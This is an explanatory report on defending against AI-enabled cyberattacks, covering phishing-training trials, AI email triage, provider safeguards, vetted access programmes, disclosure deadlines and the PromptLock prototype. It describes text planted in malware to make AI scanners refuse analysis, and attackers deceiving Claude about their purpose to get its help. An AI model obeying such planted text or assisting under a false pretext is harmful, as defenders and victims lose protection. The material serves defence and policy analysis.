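The best evidence on phishing training comes from the same hospital system whose filter blocks 15 million emails a month. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) studied more than 19,500 of the system's employees over eight months in 2023, using ten simulated phishing emails. They randomly assigned the employees to five groups. Anyone who clicked on a simulated email got some form of lesson in four of the groups and only an error page in the fifth.

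The trained groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the untrained group. The difference is statistically significant but small, and the choice of email mattered far more. About 2% of employees clicked on a request to reset an email password, while about 31% clicked on a notice about holiday policy. In the Braunschweig experiment, AI tailoring raised the click rate by about 4.5 points among employees with public information online, more than twice the reduction from training in San Diego. The small reduction from training also wouldn't keep out an attacker who can email hundreds of people and needs only one click.

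The effect is small partly because few people read the lessons. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24%. Those who completed an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to click later, but they may already have been more careful. Ho and colleagues also found no significant link between clicking and how recently employees had taken their annual security course. That result is less certain than the one about lessons after a click, because the course dates were not randomly assigned.

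*Breaking Bad Email Habits*, by Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), appears to show that phishing training does harm. The study covered 17 simulated phishing campaigns sent to 19,341 staff of a large university between 2016 and 2020. Of the staff who clicked in one campaign, 20% clicked in the next, compared with 9% of those who had not clicked. Much of that gap exists because some people are always more likely to click. After adjusting for this, the researchers estimate that clicking and then seeing the lesson that followed raised the chance of clicking next time by between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points. They suspect that people learned that clicking leads to nothing worse than a friendly web page.

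But everyone who clicked saw a lesson, so the study cannot show how the same people would have behaved without one. Clicking may make people bolder and the lesson may only partly correct this, which would fit the small benefit in San Diego. The effect nearly disappeared when the lesson appealed to emotion and explained how to report suspicious emails. This result is promising enough to test in a trial, but it is not yet reliable because there were only 17 campaigns and the lessons were not chosen at random.

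*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues, 2025) reports a much more positive result. It followed more than 1,300 employees at 20 European companies with the same owner. Anyone who fell for a simulated phishing email had to complete a lesson before going back to work, and successful attacks halved within six months. Making the lesson compulsory avoids the problem seen in San Diego, where most people closed the page. However, the programme covered all employees, so there was no untrained group for comparison. The emails' success rates also ranged from 0% to 36%, so a change in which emails people received could have produced much of the improvement. Compulsory lessons are worth testing in a trial with a control group, but the San Diego result is the safer guide to what ordinary training achieves.

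### AI that sorts reported emails

When employees report suspicious emails, somebody has to read the reports, and most of them turn out to be harmless. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, tested a Microsoft product that sorts them. Bono works for Microsoft. He randomly divided 167 professional analysts into three groups and gave each analyst 25 reported emails:

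- **Control (52 analysts):** the emails came in random order, without AI.
- **Aware (56 analysts):** the emails that the AI had judged malicious came first, and the analysts saw its verdicts and reasons.
- **Blind (59 analysts):** the emails came in the AI's order, but the analysts did not know that AI was involved.

In the headline result, analysts using the AI found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. This assumes they read only the emails the AI flags and that the AI makes no mistakes, which was true for the 93 emails in Bono's collection. Only 11 of those were malicious, so most of the gain comes from not reading the other 82. With a less accurate AI and a higher share of malicious emails, analysts still find 3.1 times as many per minute.

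Bono also planted wrong verdicts to see whether the analysts would catch them. When the AI wrongly called a malicious email harmless, 46% of the aware group missed it, compared with 17% of the control group. Each analyst saw one such email, so the percentages fit 26 of 56 people and 9 of 52. The 29-point difference has a 95% confidence interval of about 12 to 46 points. The analysts very probably trusted the AI when they should not have.

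Bono concludes that people add little by rereading emails the AI has cleared, so a company may as well let the AI close those reports by itself. That saves the most time, but nobody then sees the malicious emails it wrongly clears. Suppose the AI flags 80 out of 100 malicious emails and analysts recognise 88% of those, as they did in the trial. They would catch 70% of the malicious emails, compared with 79% for the control group, which had no AI. After adjusting for the analysts' experience, Bono puts the loss at 4 percentage points and finds it statistically insignificant, but a trial of this size could easily miss a real loss of that kind. A company could reduce the risk by having analysts check a random sample of the cleared emails without seeing the AI's verdict. It could also use the sample to estimate how often the AI is wrong.

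### When malware is written for an AI reader

Security teams also use language models to examine suspicious code, and some attackers are trying to prevent this. ESET found that UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group, had put text in a malicious script used against a target in Ukraine, meant to make an AI scanner refuse to examine the rest of the file. ESET calls the technique GuardBreaker. BugsToday's *Russian Malware Is Trying to Attack Your AI Security Analyst* (2026) points out that no public report names a product that the technique has fooled, and nobody has shown how often it works.

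The danger depends on how the rest of the system treats a refusal. A scanner can label a file harmful, label it harmless or give no answer. If the surrounding software records only whether the scanner raised an alarm, it treats "no answer" the same as "harmless" and lets the file through. A refusal should never count as a clean result. ESET recommends that a missing answer trigger further checks, and that no single model be able to declare code safe on its own.

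Security software can then automatically run the file on an isolated test machine and watch what it does. The text that UAC-0099 added has no effect when the script runs, so it does not hide the script from behavioural detection. ESET's advice to combine several kinds of check is sound, even though the company sells products that do this.

### Which measures have the best evidence

| Rank | Measure | Best evidence | What it supports |
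|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Phishing training | Randomised trial with over 19,500 employees | A small benefit |
| 2 | AI sorting of reported emails | Randomised trial with 167 analysts | A large saving of time, with some risk of missed attacks |
| 3 | Logins that a fake page cannot capture | The design, and Google's record with its own staff | Very strong protection against fake login pages |
| 4 | Behavioural detection | Unit 42's 12 samples from five families | It catches at least some AI-enabled malware |
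| 5 | Fast isolation | Timings from individual attacks | People alone may respond too slowly |
| 6 | Email filtering | Volumes at one hospital system | Filters remove a great deal of unwanted email, but not all of it |
| 7 | Limits on installing software | How the measure works, and the fake programs it would have blocked | It should stop unapproved programs |
| 8 | Confirming requests another way | How the measure works, and incidents such as Arup's | It should work if the recipient chooses the channel |

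AI models that watch conversations would come last, because Xu and colleagues tested them only on scripts.

These measures are listed by how well they have been tested, not in the order an employer should buy them. Training comes first, but the best test found that it does little. Phishing-resistant login has been tested less rigorously but probably prevents far more harm, since it still works after somebody has clicked a phishing link. Large employers usually introduce it one department at a time. If they chose the order of departments at random, those still waiting would serve as a control group, and the employers could measure the benefit at almost no extra cost.

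## What AI providers can prevent

Email filters, passkeys and behavioural detection protect the people and companies under attack. AI providers can act earlier by refusing to write malware, and they can sometimes disable malware already running on a victim's device. But they control only their own systems, and a request that looks like an attacker's may come from a defender.

### Stopping a request, an account or a key

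Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for ransomware. But a model has to recognise the harm from what the user tells it, and GTG-1002, a suspected Chinese state group, got Claude's help by lying about the purpose of its work.

Providers use classifiers, separate programs that check a model's inputs and outputs and block what they recognise as prohibited. Guru and colleagues report that Anthropic blocks ransomware development and mass data theft in real time on its most capable models. Users whose work is dual-use can apply to a vetting programme.

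Suppose a model refuses 70% of harmful requests and a classifier blocks 80%. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 6% of harmful requests get past both (0.3 × 0.2). If both miss the same well-disguised requests, up to 20% get through. A second check therefore helps most when it looks for something different from the first.

Some attacks become visible only over many requests, so providers also investigate and ban accounts. Guru and colleagues found that the most dangerous users often did not stand out by the number or kind of techniques they asked about. The clearest warning sign was a request for help moving from one computer to another inside a victim's network. The 54 users who made such requests had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all 832 users. Someone who needs that help has usually broken in already, so a ban can limit the damage but cannot prevent the intrusion.

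Providers can also disrupt malware that calls an AI model while it runs, because it stops working properly without the model. If researchers find an access key inside one copy, the provider can cancel the key and cut off every other copy that uses it, even on devices with no security software. A malware signature, by contrast, protects only the customers of security vendors that have it. Google disabled the resources behind PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSPY, but neither program had any known victims, so these cases do not show how much harm cutting off a model prevents.

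Disabling accounts requires nothing of legitimate defenders in advance, but Google might cut off a researcher whose tests resemble an attack.

Providers can also warn others. Microsoft thanked Anthropic and OpenAI for helping it investigate the hotel Wi-Fi attacks. Such warnings matter because a banned attacker can open an account with another company. CLOSEDQUORUM, the password stealer that queries up to four commercial models, could keep working if only one provider cut it off.

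### Project Glasswing

A provider can also decide not to release a model to the public. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which had found previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, would use the model to find and fix flaws before attackers could exploit them. More than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use. According to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), about 150 more organisations could join in June if they met Anthropic's requirements.

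The partners found flaws much faster than anyone could fix them. In a May update, Anthropic reported more than 10,000 serious flaws and said progress now depended on how quickly people could verify, disclose and patch them. By July the total had reached at least 129,000 verified flaws of all kinds, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). In October Anthropic (2026) conceded that "we haven't yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk."

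Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, examined 300 flaws publicly credited to Anthropic or Glasswing and found that attackers had exploited only two. Software makers may have fixed the flaws in time, or most of the flaws may have been of little use to attackers. The 300 equal only about 0.2% of Glasswing's total, and nobody knows whether the rest are similar.

### What vetted access asks of a defender

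Anthropic and OpenAI both run programmes that relax their safeguards for people who can prove who they are and what they do. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (April 2026) described OpenAI as moving from restricting what its models could do towards checking who was using them, and contrasted this with Anthropic's approach. The two companies' approaches have since become more alike. Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program in October and moved Glasswing's members into its top tier, while OpenAI's trusted access programme, now called Daybreak, has two tiers.

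| Tier | Who can apply | Main requirements | Work it is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Proof of identity, a description of the work, a second login check | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, confirming flaws |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Background checks, company-controlled devices, evidence of professional testing | Authorised break-in tests and exploit development |
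| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Authority to test critical systems, and a review involving the US government | Testing systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Proof of identity and a physical security key for individuals; business checks for organisations | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, checking patches |
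| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Separate approval and a company-wide login system | Authorised break-in tests and exploit development |

An independent malware researcher can apply to Anthropic with a passport and a paid account, and may also have to take a live selfie. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets a target of two days for a decision. Approved researchers can use a Mythos model, which was available only to Glasswing's partners in April. OpenAI requires individuals to be 18 or over and have a paid plan, and some of its models refuse their requests less often. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its standard safeguards unless the user has Daybreak Red, which individuals cannot normally apply for.

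A small company that tests other firms' security must prove more to get Red Team Access. It needs two certified testers, public information about its services, evidence of recent work, and either formal recognition in the field or a business registration at least a year old. Anthropic aims to decide within two weeks, but says reviews are taking longer because of high demand. The company would then need another approval before using Claude on its customers' systems. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* limits Daybreak access to an organisation's internal security work.

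Anthropic tested its access tiers on 50 security tasks using Opus 5.5. The Hacker News reports that the safeguards blocked all 50 tasks for users without vetted access and 46 for those with Defense Access. They blocked none for users with Red Team Access, and the model completed 34, the same number as with no safeguards. The results do not show how well the safeguards resist someone who hides the purpose of a request, or how often they block harmless work. The results also mean that Anthropic depends mainly on vetting and monitoring to prevent misuse by companies with Red Team Access. Anthropic still prohibits extortion, mass destruction of data and some other activities in every tier.

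A professional record is imperfect evidence of good intentions. One suspected ShinyHunters affiliate told Claude they had collected bug bounties (rewards for reporting security flaws) from two of the companies they had broken into and extorted.

### No cyberattacks found on Anthropic's strongest models

Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models between December 2025 and August 2026. Every cyberattack in its September report used Haiku, Sonnet or Opus. Anthropic says safeguards greatly reduce the Fable and Mythos models' ability to perform harmful cyber tasks, and these safeguards may well be why attackers used other models.

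But attackers had little time to use the strongest models. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April and at first gave it to about 50 organisations. On 2 June it was still promising to release models of that class to everyone within weeks, according to 9to5Mac's *Anthropic expands Glasswing as it promises public Claude Mythos-class model releases* (2026), so the public had less than three months of the period in which to misuse them. The period also ended before October, when Anthropic let individuals apply to use Mythos models.

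Even with no safeguards, a model that few people use may not appear in any reported attack. Suppose the Fable and Mythos models accounted for 3% of Claude's use and Anthropic uncovered 20 serious operations. If attackers chose models in the same proportions as everyone else, there would be a 54% chance (0.97²⁰) that none of the 20 used Fable or Mythos.

Anthropic can also report only the misuse it detects. It found one case of someone misusing a Fable or Mythos model for distillation (training another model on its answers), so the safeguards against cyberattacks did not keep every abuser away. The absence of reported attacks would be more informative if Anthropic published how often people tried to use each model for attacks, how many of those attempts it blocked and how much each model was used.

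One case offers more direct evidence that withholding a model can work. A Russian-speaking criminal, whom Anthropic calls GTG-50020, used stolen customer keys to try to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. The criminal attacked about 30 AI companies in four days and tried more than a dozen ways of getting to the model, all of which failed. One determined attacker's failure is better evidence than an absence of reported attacks, but it does not prove that a state's intelligence service would fail too.

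### Where a provider's control ends

The developer of an open-weight model can train it to refuse harmful requests before publishing it, but users can alter the model once they download it, and the developer cannot revoke their access. The phishing experiment on 7,741 university staff used only open models running on the researchers' own hardware, so no provider would have known if a criminal had sent the same emails.

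Stolen access is harder to detect than a suspicious new account because the requests seem to come from a real customer. The hacker who attacked European political parties and media outlets ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, mixing the malicious requests with the owners' traffic. Criminals also sell stolen keys through unofficial resellers, some of which cheat their own customers. The group GTG-50021 offered cheap access to Claude, secretly supplied a different model, and stole the buyers' Anthropic logins.

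Keys that expire quickly limit the damage from theft. Anthropic's Defense Access requires users to replace keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December it will stop accepting long-lived keys. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliate who used one company's key for about three weeks would have needed at least two more keys under the seven-day rule. A thief who still has access to the victim's computer may be able to steal the replacements too.

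Stricter account checks cannot solve the problem of malicious requests that look ordinary. Code that copies files can belong to a backup program or spyware, and a well-written message to an accountant can be genuine or phishing. In the attackers' prompt logs that Biasini studied, the models' safeguards had stopped very little. This tempers the result of Anthropic's test, in which safeguards stopped every task for users without vetted access.

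### Whether to restrict access

Restrictions can hinder defenders more than attackers when nearly all security work is legitimate. Suppose 1,000 of a million daily security requests are malicious. A classifier that catches 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly blocks 2% of the others would block 950 malicious requests and about 20,000 legitimate ones. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says the company's generally available models block most cyber work, so defenders who need more have to apply for broader access.

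Some defenders will be refused access. Anthropic says it is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because they might pass on or repurpose the model's abilities. The concern is reasonable, but the policy could count against companies like the drone-component makers that GTG-20006 stole from. The US government helps review the top tier, so it also has influence over which foreign defenders get the most permissive access.

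Even approved defenders depend on the provider. OpenAI has apologised for an error that disrupted some users' access, and it told users who were asked to verify again that doing so would not guarantee that their access would be restored. In late October OpenAI told members that it would use some of their Daybreak sessions to improve its models, even if they had opted out of sharing data. Security professionals feared that their work would train competing products. Johnson (2026) reported in *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* that the company then said members could still opt out of training and that it would use the data only to prevent abuse.

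These problems are part of the case for open weights. A hospital can run an open model on its own computers without sending patient data or details of its security flaws to another company, and no provider can withdraw the model during an attack. Defenders who can't pass a foreign company's checks can use it too. Independent researchers can examine how the model works, which a hosted service rarely allows.

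Attackers can use open models without permission, but GTG-50020 tried hard to get a restricted one and failed. Mark Lambert, chief product officer of the security company ArmorCode, was therefore only partly right when he told SecurityBrief that "Attackers have never waited for permission to use powerful AI". He was promoting his company's own vetted access to Claude.

Advocates of gating answer that the strongest models can do things most attackers cannot. In November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to a limited number of approved customers. It built on work in which GPT-6 had found at least 81 new flaws in the Firefox browser and developed exploits for 948 flaws in the core of Linux. OpenAI says software makers have fixed them all. If criminals had run the same search first, they could have attacked users before a fix existed.

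Restricting access to a model only delays attackers, so the value of doing so depends on what defenders do with the time. Suppose a freely available model matches the restricted one after six months. If defenders have found 1,000 flaws and fix 100 a month, 400 will still be unfixed when attackers can use that model to look for them. Anthropic acknowledges that fixing flaws is now the bottleneck, which weakens the case for restricting access, though fixing 600 flaws would still be a large benefit.

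AI providers have the strongest case for restricting access to abilities that open models lack, such as finding large numbers of zero-day vulnerabilities. The case for blocking help with phishing emails or simple scripts is much weaker, because open models already write these well enough. Blocking such tasks inconveniences defenders and the least determined attackers, but other attackers can run an open model.

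### Legal duties

The European Union's AI Act lists offensive cyber capabilities among the possible systemic risks of general-purpose AI, meaning large-scale harms to society from the most capable models. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable new models have had to test them, reduce these risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. Companies can show that they comply by following the EU's voluntary code of practice, which requires signatories to always assess four risks, including cyber offence.

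The Act does not specify which requests providers must block, nor does it require them to vet users. Providers of open-weight models are exempt from some of its other duties, but not from those on systemic risk.

A California law in force since January 2026 requires the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state. The law counts a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight as a catastrophic risk only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, and most ransomware attacks would fall well short of those thresholds.

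Small models mostly fall outside these rules. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A common estimate is that training takes six calculations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. By that estimate, a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 7 × 10²³ calculations, less than a tenth of the threshold. The open models in the university phishing experiment were also small.

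## How research on AI-enabled attacks is disclosed

In coordinated disclosure, researchers report a flaw to those who can fix it before they tell the public. This works well when the flaw is in one product and its maker can repair it. Much of the research on AI-enabled attacks, however, concerns things nobody can patch, such as how well a model deceives people.

### From private report to publication

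Suppose a researcher finds that intruders can read other people's files on a popular file-sharing server. She privately sends the maker enough evidence to reproduce the flaw. The maker acknowledges her report and confirms the problem, and the two agree on a deadline for a fix. Once the fix is out, she gives users time to install it and then publishes the details, so that others can check the fix and look for the same mistake elsewhere.

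Since 2021, Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, has given makers 90 days to release a fix and users another 30 to install it before publishing the details. Under this *90+30 policy*, if the fix comes out on day 47, the team publishes on day 77. If there is no fix by day 90, it publishes anyway, though it may allow 14 more days when a fix is nearly ready. The maker gets only seven days if attackers are already using the flaw.

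Researchers sometimes publish a flaw before it is fixed because, without a deadline, the product's maker could postpone the work indefinitely. Google (2015) also argued that advanced attackers often already know about the flaws its researchers find in prominent products. Project Zero has seldom had to publish without a fix. Of 1,927 flaws covered by Project Zero (2019), makers fixed 1,629 within 90 days and another 238 in the extra fortnight, leaving 60, or about 3%, still unfixed.

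Some software makers never reply to vulnerability reports. From January 2027, under Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, the company will wait 15 days for a reply and then ask an outside coordinator for help, since the coordinator may have contacts that Anthropic lacks. If the coordinator gets no reply either, Anthropic will still publish the vulnerability when the original deadline expires.

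### Shorter deadlines

Project Zero and Anthropic announced shorter disclosure deadlines in November 2026. *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Project Zero will cut its deadline to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 days in January 2028. Anthropic announced a faster change in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026). *AI找漏洞太快* (IT之家, 2026), a Chinese news report, compares the new rules with the old ones.

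| Policy | Time to fix a flaw | Time if attackers already use it | Wait between fix and full details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Zero, since 2021 | 90 days | 7 days | 30 days |
| Anthropic, until the end of 2026 | 90 days | 7 days | 45 days |
| Anthropic, from January 2027 | 30 days for serious flaws, 45 for others | 7 days | 30 days |

The main reason for the shorter deadline, Zorz (2026) explains in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, is that AI makes it more likely that somebody else will find the same flaw. Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of finding a flaw in any given month, or about 14% over 90 days. If AI raises the monthly chance to 20%, the 90-day chance rises to 49%, but fixing the flaw within 30 days cuts it to 20%.

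Attackers can also learn about a flaw by studying the fix. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, argues that Project Zero's 30 days for installing updates are "no longer meaningful" because models let attackers work out the details almost as soon as the fix is released. Anthropic will still wait 30 days, which makes sense if some attackers are slower than Silvanovich assumes, and she calls her assumption imperfect.

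Shorter deadlines help only if makers can meet them. By 2 November Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects and knew of fixes for 629 of them (12%). This rate is not comparable with Project Zero's 97%, because many of the reports may have been recent and Anthropic may not have heard about every fix. But volunteers run many open-source projects, and a deadline does little to speed up a fix if they have no time to work on it. Anthropic is allowing 30 more days for serious flaws that have already passed the old 90-day limit. It will then start publishing those still unfixed, and attackers could read about them too.

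Anthropic tries to limit the burden its vulnerability reports place on software maintainers. A person checks each report before it goes out. The company labels flaws that AI found, suggests a fix where it can, and tries to agree on a pace with a project before sending it many reports. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) also covers flaws that AI finds in other organisations' software.

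### Findings that nobody can patch

The 90-day deadline makes sense because it gives the maker time to remove the flaw. When Czybik and colleagues found that AI-tailored emails drew more clicks than generic ones, they had no maker to notify, because the open models they used were already beyond their developers' control. Email providers could have blocked that particular campaign, but an attacker would send different emails from different addresses. Waiting 90 days to publish would not have made the university's staff less likely to click on an invitation that interested them.

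A model's general ability, such as finding software flaws, is a slightly easier case. The provider can add safeguards, but a competitor's model may soon have the same ability. Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* proposes that model developers create a process for telling each other about serious risks and ways to reduce them. This could work well for a weakness that several companies' safeguards share, but it would be less useful for an ability that customers pay for, such as writing persuasive emails, because developers are unlikely to block it.

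### Research ethics

Researchers with no vendor to notify must still consider the people their work might harm. The best-known guide is the Menlo Report, which the US Department of Homeland Security published in 2012. It adapts the ethical principles of medical and behavioural research to computing, where one experiment can affect thousands of people who never meet the researcher. Its four principles are respect for persons, beneficence, justice, and respect for law and the public interest.

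In the United States, institutional review boards, which protect the people being studied, must approve much research on human subjects. These boards can miss the risks of security research. In 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota sent deliberately flawed code to the maintainers of Linux to see whether they would accept it. The university's board decided this was not research on humans, although the experiment depended on deceiving people. After the maintainers objected in 2021, the researchers withdrew their paper from the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading security conference.

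Conferences can enforce ethics by rejecting papers. USENIX Security, which accepted the phishing study, requires authors to discuss the ethics of their work and to share their data and code or explain why they can't. The IEEE symposium has advised authors to give vendors 45 to 90 days' notice before publishing a flaw. But reviewers usually see a paper after the experiment is over, when it is too late to protect the people who took part.

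### How the phishing experiment treated its participants

As is common in Europe, neither the Technical University of Braunschweig nor the researchers' own institute has a review board, so the data protection officers of both institutions approved the study. Braunschweig's security officer and administration also reviewed it. The personnel council, an elected body that represents staff, had approved the mandatory phishing training that the experiment was part of.

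| Menlo principle | What researchers should do | What happened in the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Respect for persons | Let people decide whether to take part | Staff could not refuse or withdraw |
| Beneficence | Reduce harm and weigh it against the benefits | Staff got a warning beforehand, advice if they clicked, and an explanation afterwards |
| Justice | Share risks and benefits fairly | Only staff with public information online received tailored emails |
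| Respect for law and the public interest | Obey the law and be open about methods | Data protection officers approved the study, and the researchers published their method but not their code |

The researchers also read every tailored email before sending it and removed four. They recorded clicks anonymously, and nobody faced a penalty for clicking.

The lack of consent is harder to defend. Czybik and colleagues argue that the experiment added little risk because the university would have sent its staff generic phishing emails anyway. This is convincing for people who received only generic emails and were not profiled, but less so for the roughly 4,000 whose public information the researchers compiled into personal profiles. Ordinary training would not have involved such profiling. The researchers kept the profiles on their own secured servers and promised to delete them after the study,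 which limited the possible harm but did not give people a choice.

The researchers had a better reason for not letting people withdraw afterwards. To delete one person's result, they would have had to record who had clicked, and the personnel council insisted on anonymity so that the university could not punish anyone. Staff could still have opted out of profiling before the experiment and received generic emails instead, without anyone recording their clicks by name. The results would then have described only people willing to be profiled, though, who might be more or less careful than their colleagues.

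Asking for consent can also make a study less realistic, as it may have done for Heiding and colleagues, whose volunteers were expecting emails. Czybik and colleagues present their design as one possible compromise and warn against treating it as a template.

In one study of AI-generated phishing, the researchers kept participants' data private and withheld the program that turns an email address into a tailored phishing email. Official security institutions and academic researchers can request the code, subject to an ethical review and a confidentiality agreement. However, the paper names the models, prints the instructions given to them, and describes the method as straightforward to implement. Withholding the code therefore means a capable attacker has to spend some time programming, but it probably does not prevent misuse.

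### PromptLock

On 25 August 2025 Anton Cherepanov, a researcher at ESET, found ransomware on the file-checking site VirusTotal that used an open-weight OpenAI model to write code as it ran. The code searched, copied and encrypted a victim's files. ESET's *First known AI-powered ransomware uncovered* (2025) announced the discovery and called the ransomware PromptLock. ESET knew nothing about its origin except that someone in the United States had uploaded it.

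ESET said from the start that PromptLock was probably a proof of concept or unfinished. The company had seen no attacks that used it, and one destructive function seemed incomplete. The sample address for ransom payments appeared to belong to Bitcoin's anonymous creator, so a criminal seeking payment would be unlikely to use it. Even so, CyberScoop's *Researchers flag code that uses AI systems to carry out ransomware attacks* reported that ESET claimed to have found the first AI-powered ransomware "in the wild", a phrase that security researchers normally apply to malware used against real victims.

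The uploaders were researchers at New York University (NYU), including doctoral student Md Raz. They had built the program to find out whether a model could run a whole ransomware attack, and uploaded it during final testing. iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware* reports that they had not clearly marked it as academic work. According to NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*, ESET learned where the program came from two days after its announcement. ESET dated its public update 3 September, nine days after the discovery.

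The correction led to a new error when iTnews wrote that ESET had judged PromptLock to be functional ransomware made by malicious actors, although ESET had publicly suggested otherwise. ESET still calls PromptLock the first known AI-powered ransomware, which is defensible only if a laboratory prototype counts as ransomware.

*Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025) states that the team released no usable ransomware samples. This is hard to reconcile with the prototype's upload to VirusTotal, which shares files with security companies and paying customers. The statement could still be true if, as iTnews reports, the prototype did not work outside the laboratory. But ESET's *The first known AI-written ransomware* quotes Cherepanov saying that the prototype would most likely steal files and then encrypt them, though he did not consider it a serious threat. The team was more careful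 with its scripts and records of the program's behaviour, which it withheld because attackers might use them.

In CyberScoop's *NYU team behind AI-powered malware dubbed ‘PromptLock’*, Raz calls the upload "a stroke of luck" because it got people talking about the threat and possible defences. He says no major antivirus product had detected the program. ESET's products now detect it, and Cherepanov points out that security software can recognise the main program even though the code it generates keeps changing. But the researchers could have helped antivirus companies just as much, with less publicity, by sending them the files privately.

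A label inside the program naming a contact at NYU would probably have prevented the confusion over its origin, because Cherepanov could have emailed the university before ESET announced anything. But a label is not enough by itself, because a criminal could write "university research" in real ransomware. The team could have solved that problem by sending antivirus companies the files' fingerprints in advance from a university address, so that ESET could match them to what it found.

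The researchers may have wanted to test whether antivirus products would catch the program without help, and advance notice would have spoiled the test. They could have run the test on isolated machines before notifying the antivirus companies. That would also have kept the program off VirusTotal, where a label would not have stopped anyone from copying it. ESET had seen no victims, so it could have spent a few days looking for the author without putting its customers at much risk.

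OECD's *NYU Researchers Develop AI-Powered Ransomware Prototype* (2025) classifies PromptLock as a hazard, something that could cause harm but has not yet done so. This classification sensibly separates prototypes from attacks. The distinction still matters because a later Google report on AI malware used in real operations also featured PromptLock, according to NYU Tandon's *Google Uncovers Malware Using LLMs to Operate and Evade Detection*.

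### A vendor's flaw and a weakness in cryptography

Coordinated disclosure worked much as intended for the zero-day that Google believes criminals developed with AI, because the flaw was in one product and Google Threat Intelligence Group could work with its maker. Google's public report did not name the product, which made it harder for other criminals to attack users who had not updated. But those users could not tell from the report that they were at risk, so they had to rely on the maker's warnings or install every update promptly.

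The usual process is much less suited to the weaknesses that Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement on 5 December. While testing unreleased models, each company had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The problem lies in the mathematics, so a single vendor can't repair it, and organisations that use the affected algorithms have to replace them. The US post-quantum standards, designed to resist future quantum computers, are suitable replacements because they do not share the weaknesses.

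The companies told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They withheld the names of the algorithms, their own methods and the exact dates of their discoveries. They say there is no immediate threat to the public, but they are moving their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

Publishing the details after 30 or 90 days would make little sense if even these two companies need months to switch. But the details may not stay secret, because two companies found weaknesses separately, and they warn in their statement that American labs are not the only ones doing such research. They also set no date for publishing the details, whereas with a vendor's deadline everyone knows when secrecy will end.

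Notifying a government early also differs from notifying a vendor. The National Security Agency, which issued the US warning on 2 December, protects American systems but also breaks foreign encryption to gather intelligence. It therefore has a reason to keep some weaknesses secret, even while it urges Americans to replace the affected algorithms. There is no evidence that this motive influenced the companies' decisions, but an agreed publication date would reduce the concern.

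Anthropic has published cryptographic attacks when it judged the risk to be low. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that outsiders can easily verify an attack like the one on HAWK by running the code to see whether it recovers the secret keys, while the AES result takes more expert work to check. Independent cryptographers cannot check the December findings in either way unless someone shows them the work.

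Withholding details also left room for alarm. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that a week of conflicting warnings had rattled markets before the government and the companies coordinated their messages. The companies issued their statement three days after the government's warning. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) described the statement as a strong sign that no cryptographic disaster was imminent. Issuing it on 2 December might have prevented some of the alarm without revealing anything more.

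They could also have named the algorithms and kept the methods secret. Project Zero does something similar for software in a trial that Willis (2025) announced, naming the affected product within about a week of reporting a flaw but holding back the details. Naming the algorithms would help organisations decide which systems to replace first. But it would also help attackers more than naming a large program does, because an algorithm's full description may be only a few pages long, and a strong model could immediately start searching it for the weakness.

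## Whether to publish working demonstrations

After telling everyone who can fix a problem about it, a researcher still has to decide how much to publish. She could describe the attack in words, report how often it worked, or release a program that carries it out. People disagree mostly about releasing the program, because anyone who downloads it may be able to run the attack without understanding it.

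### Reasons to publish

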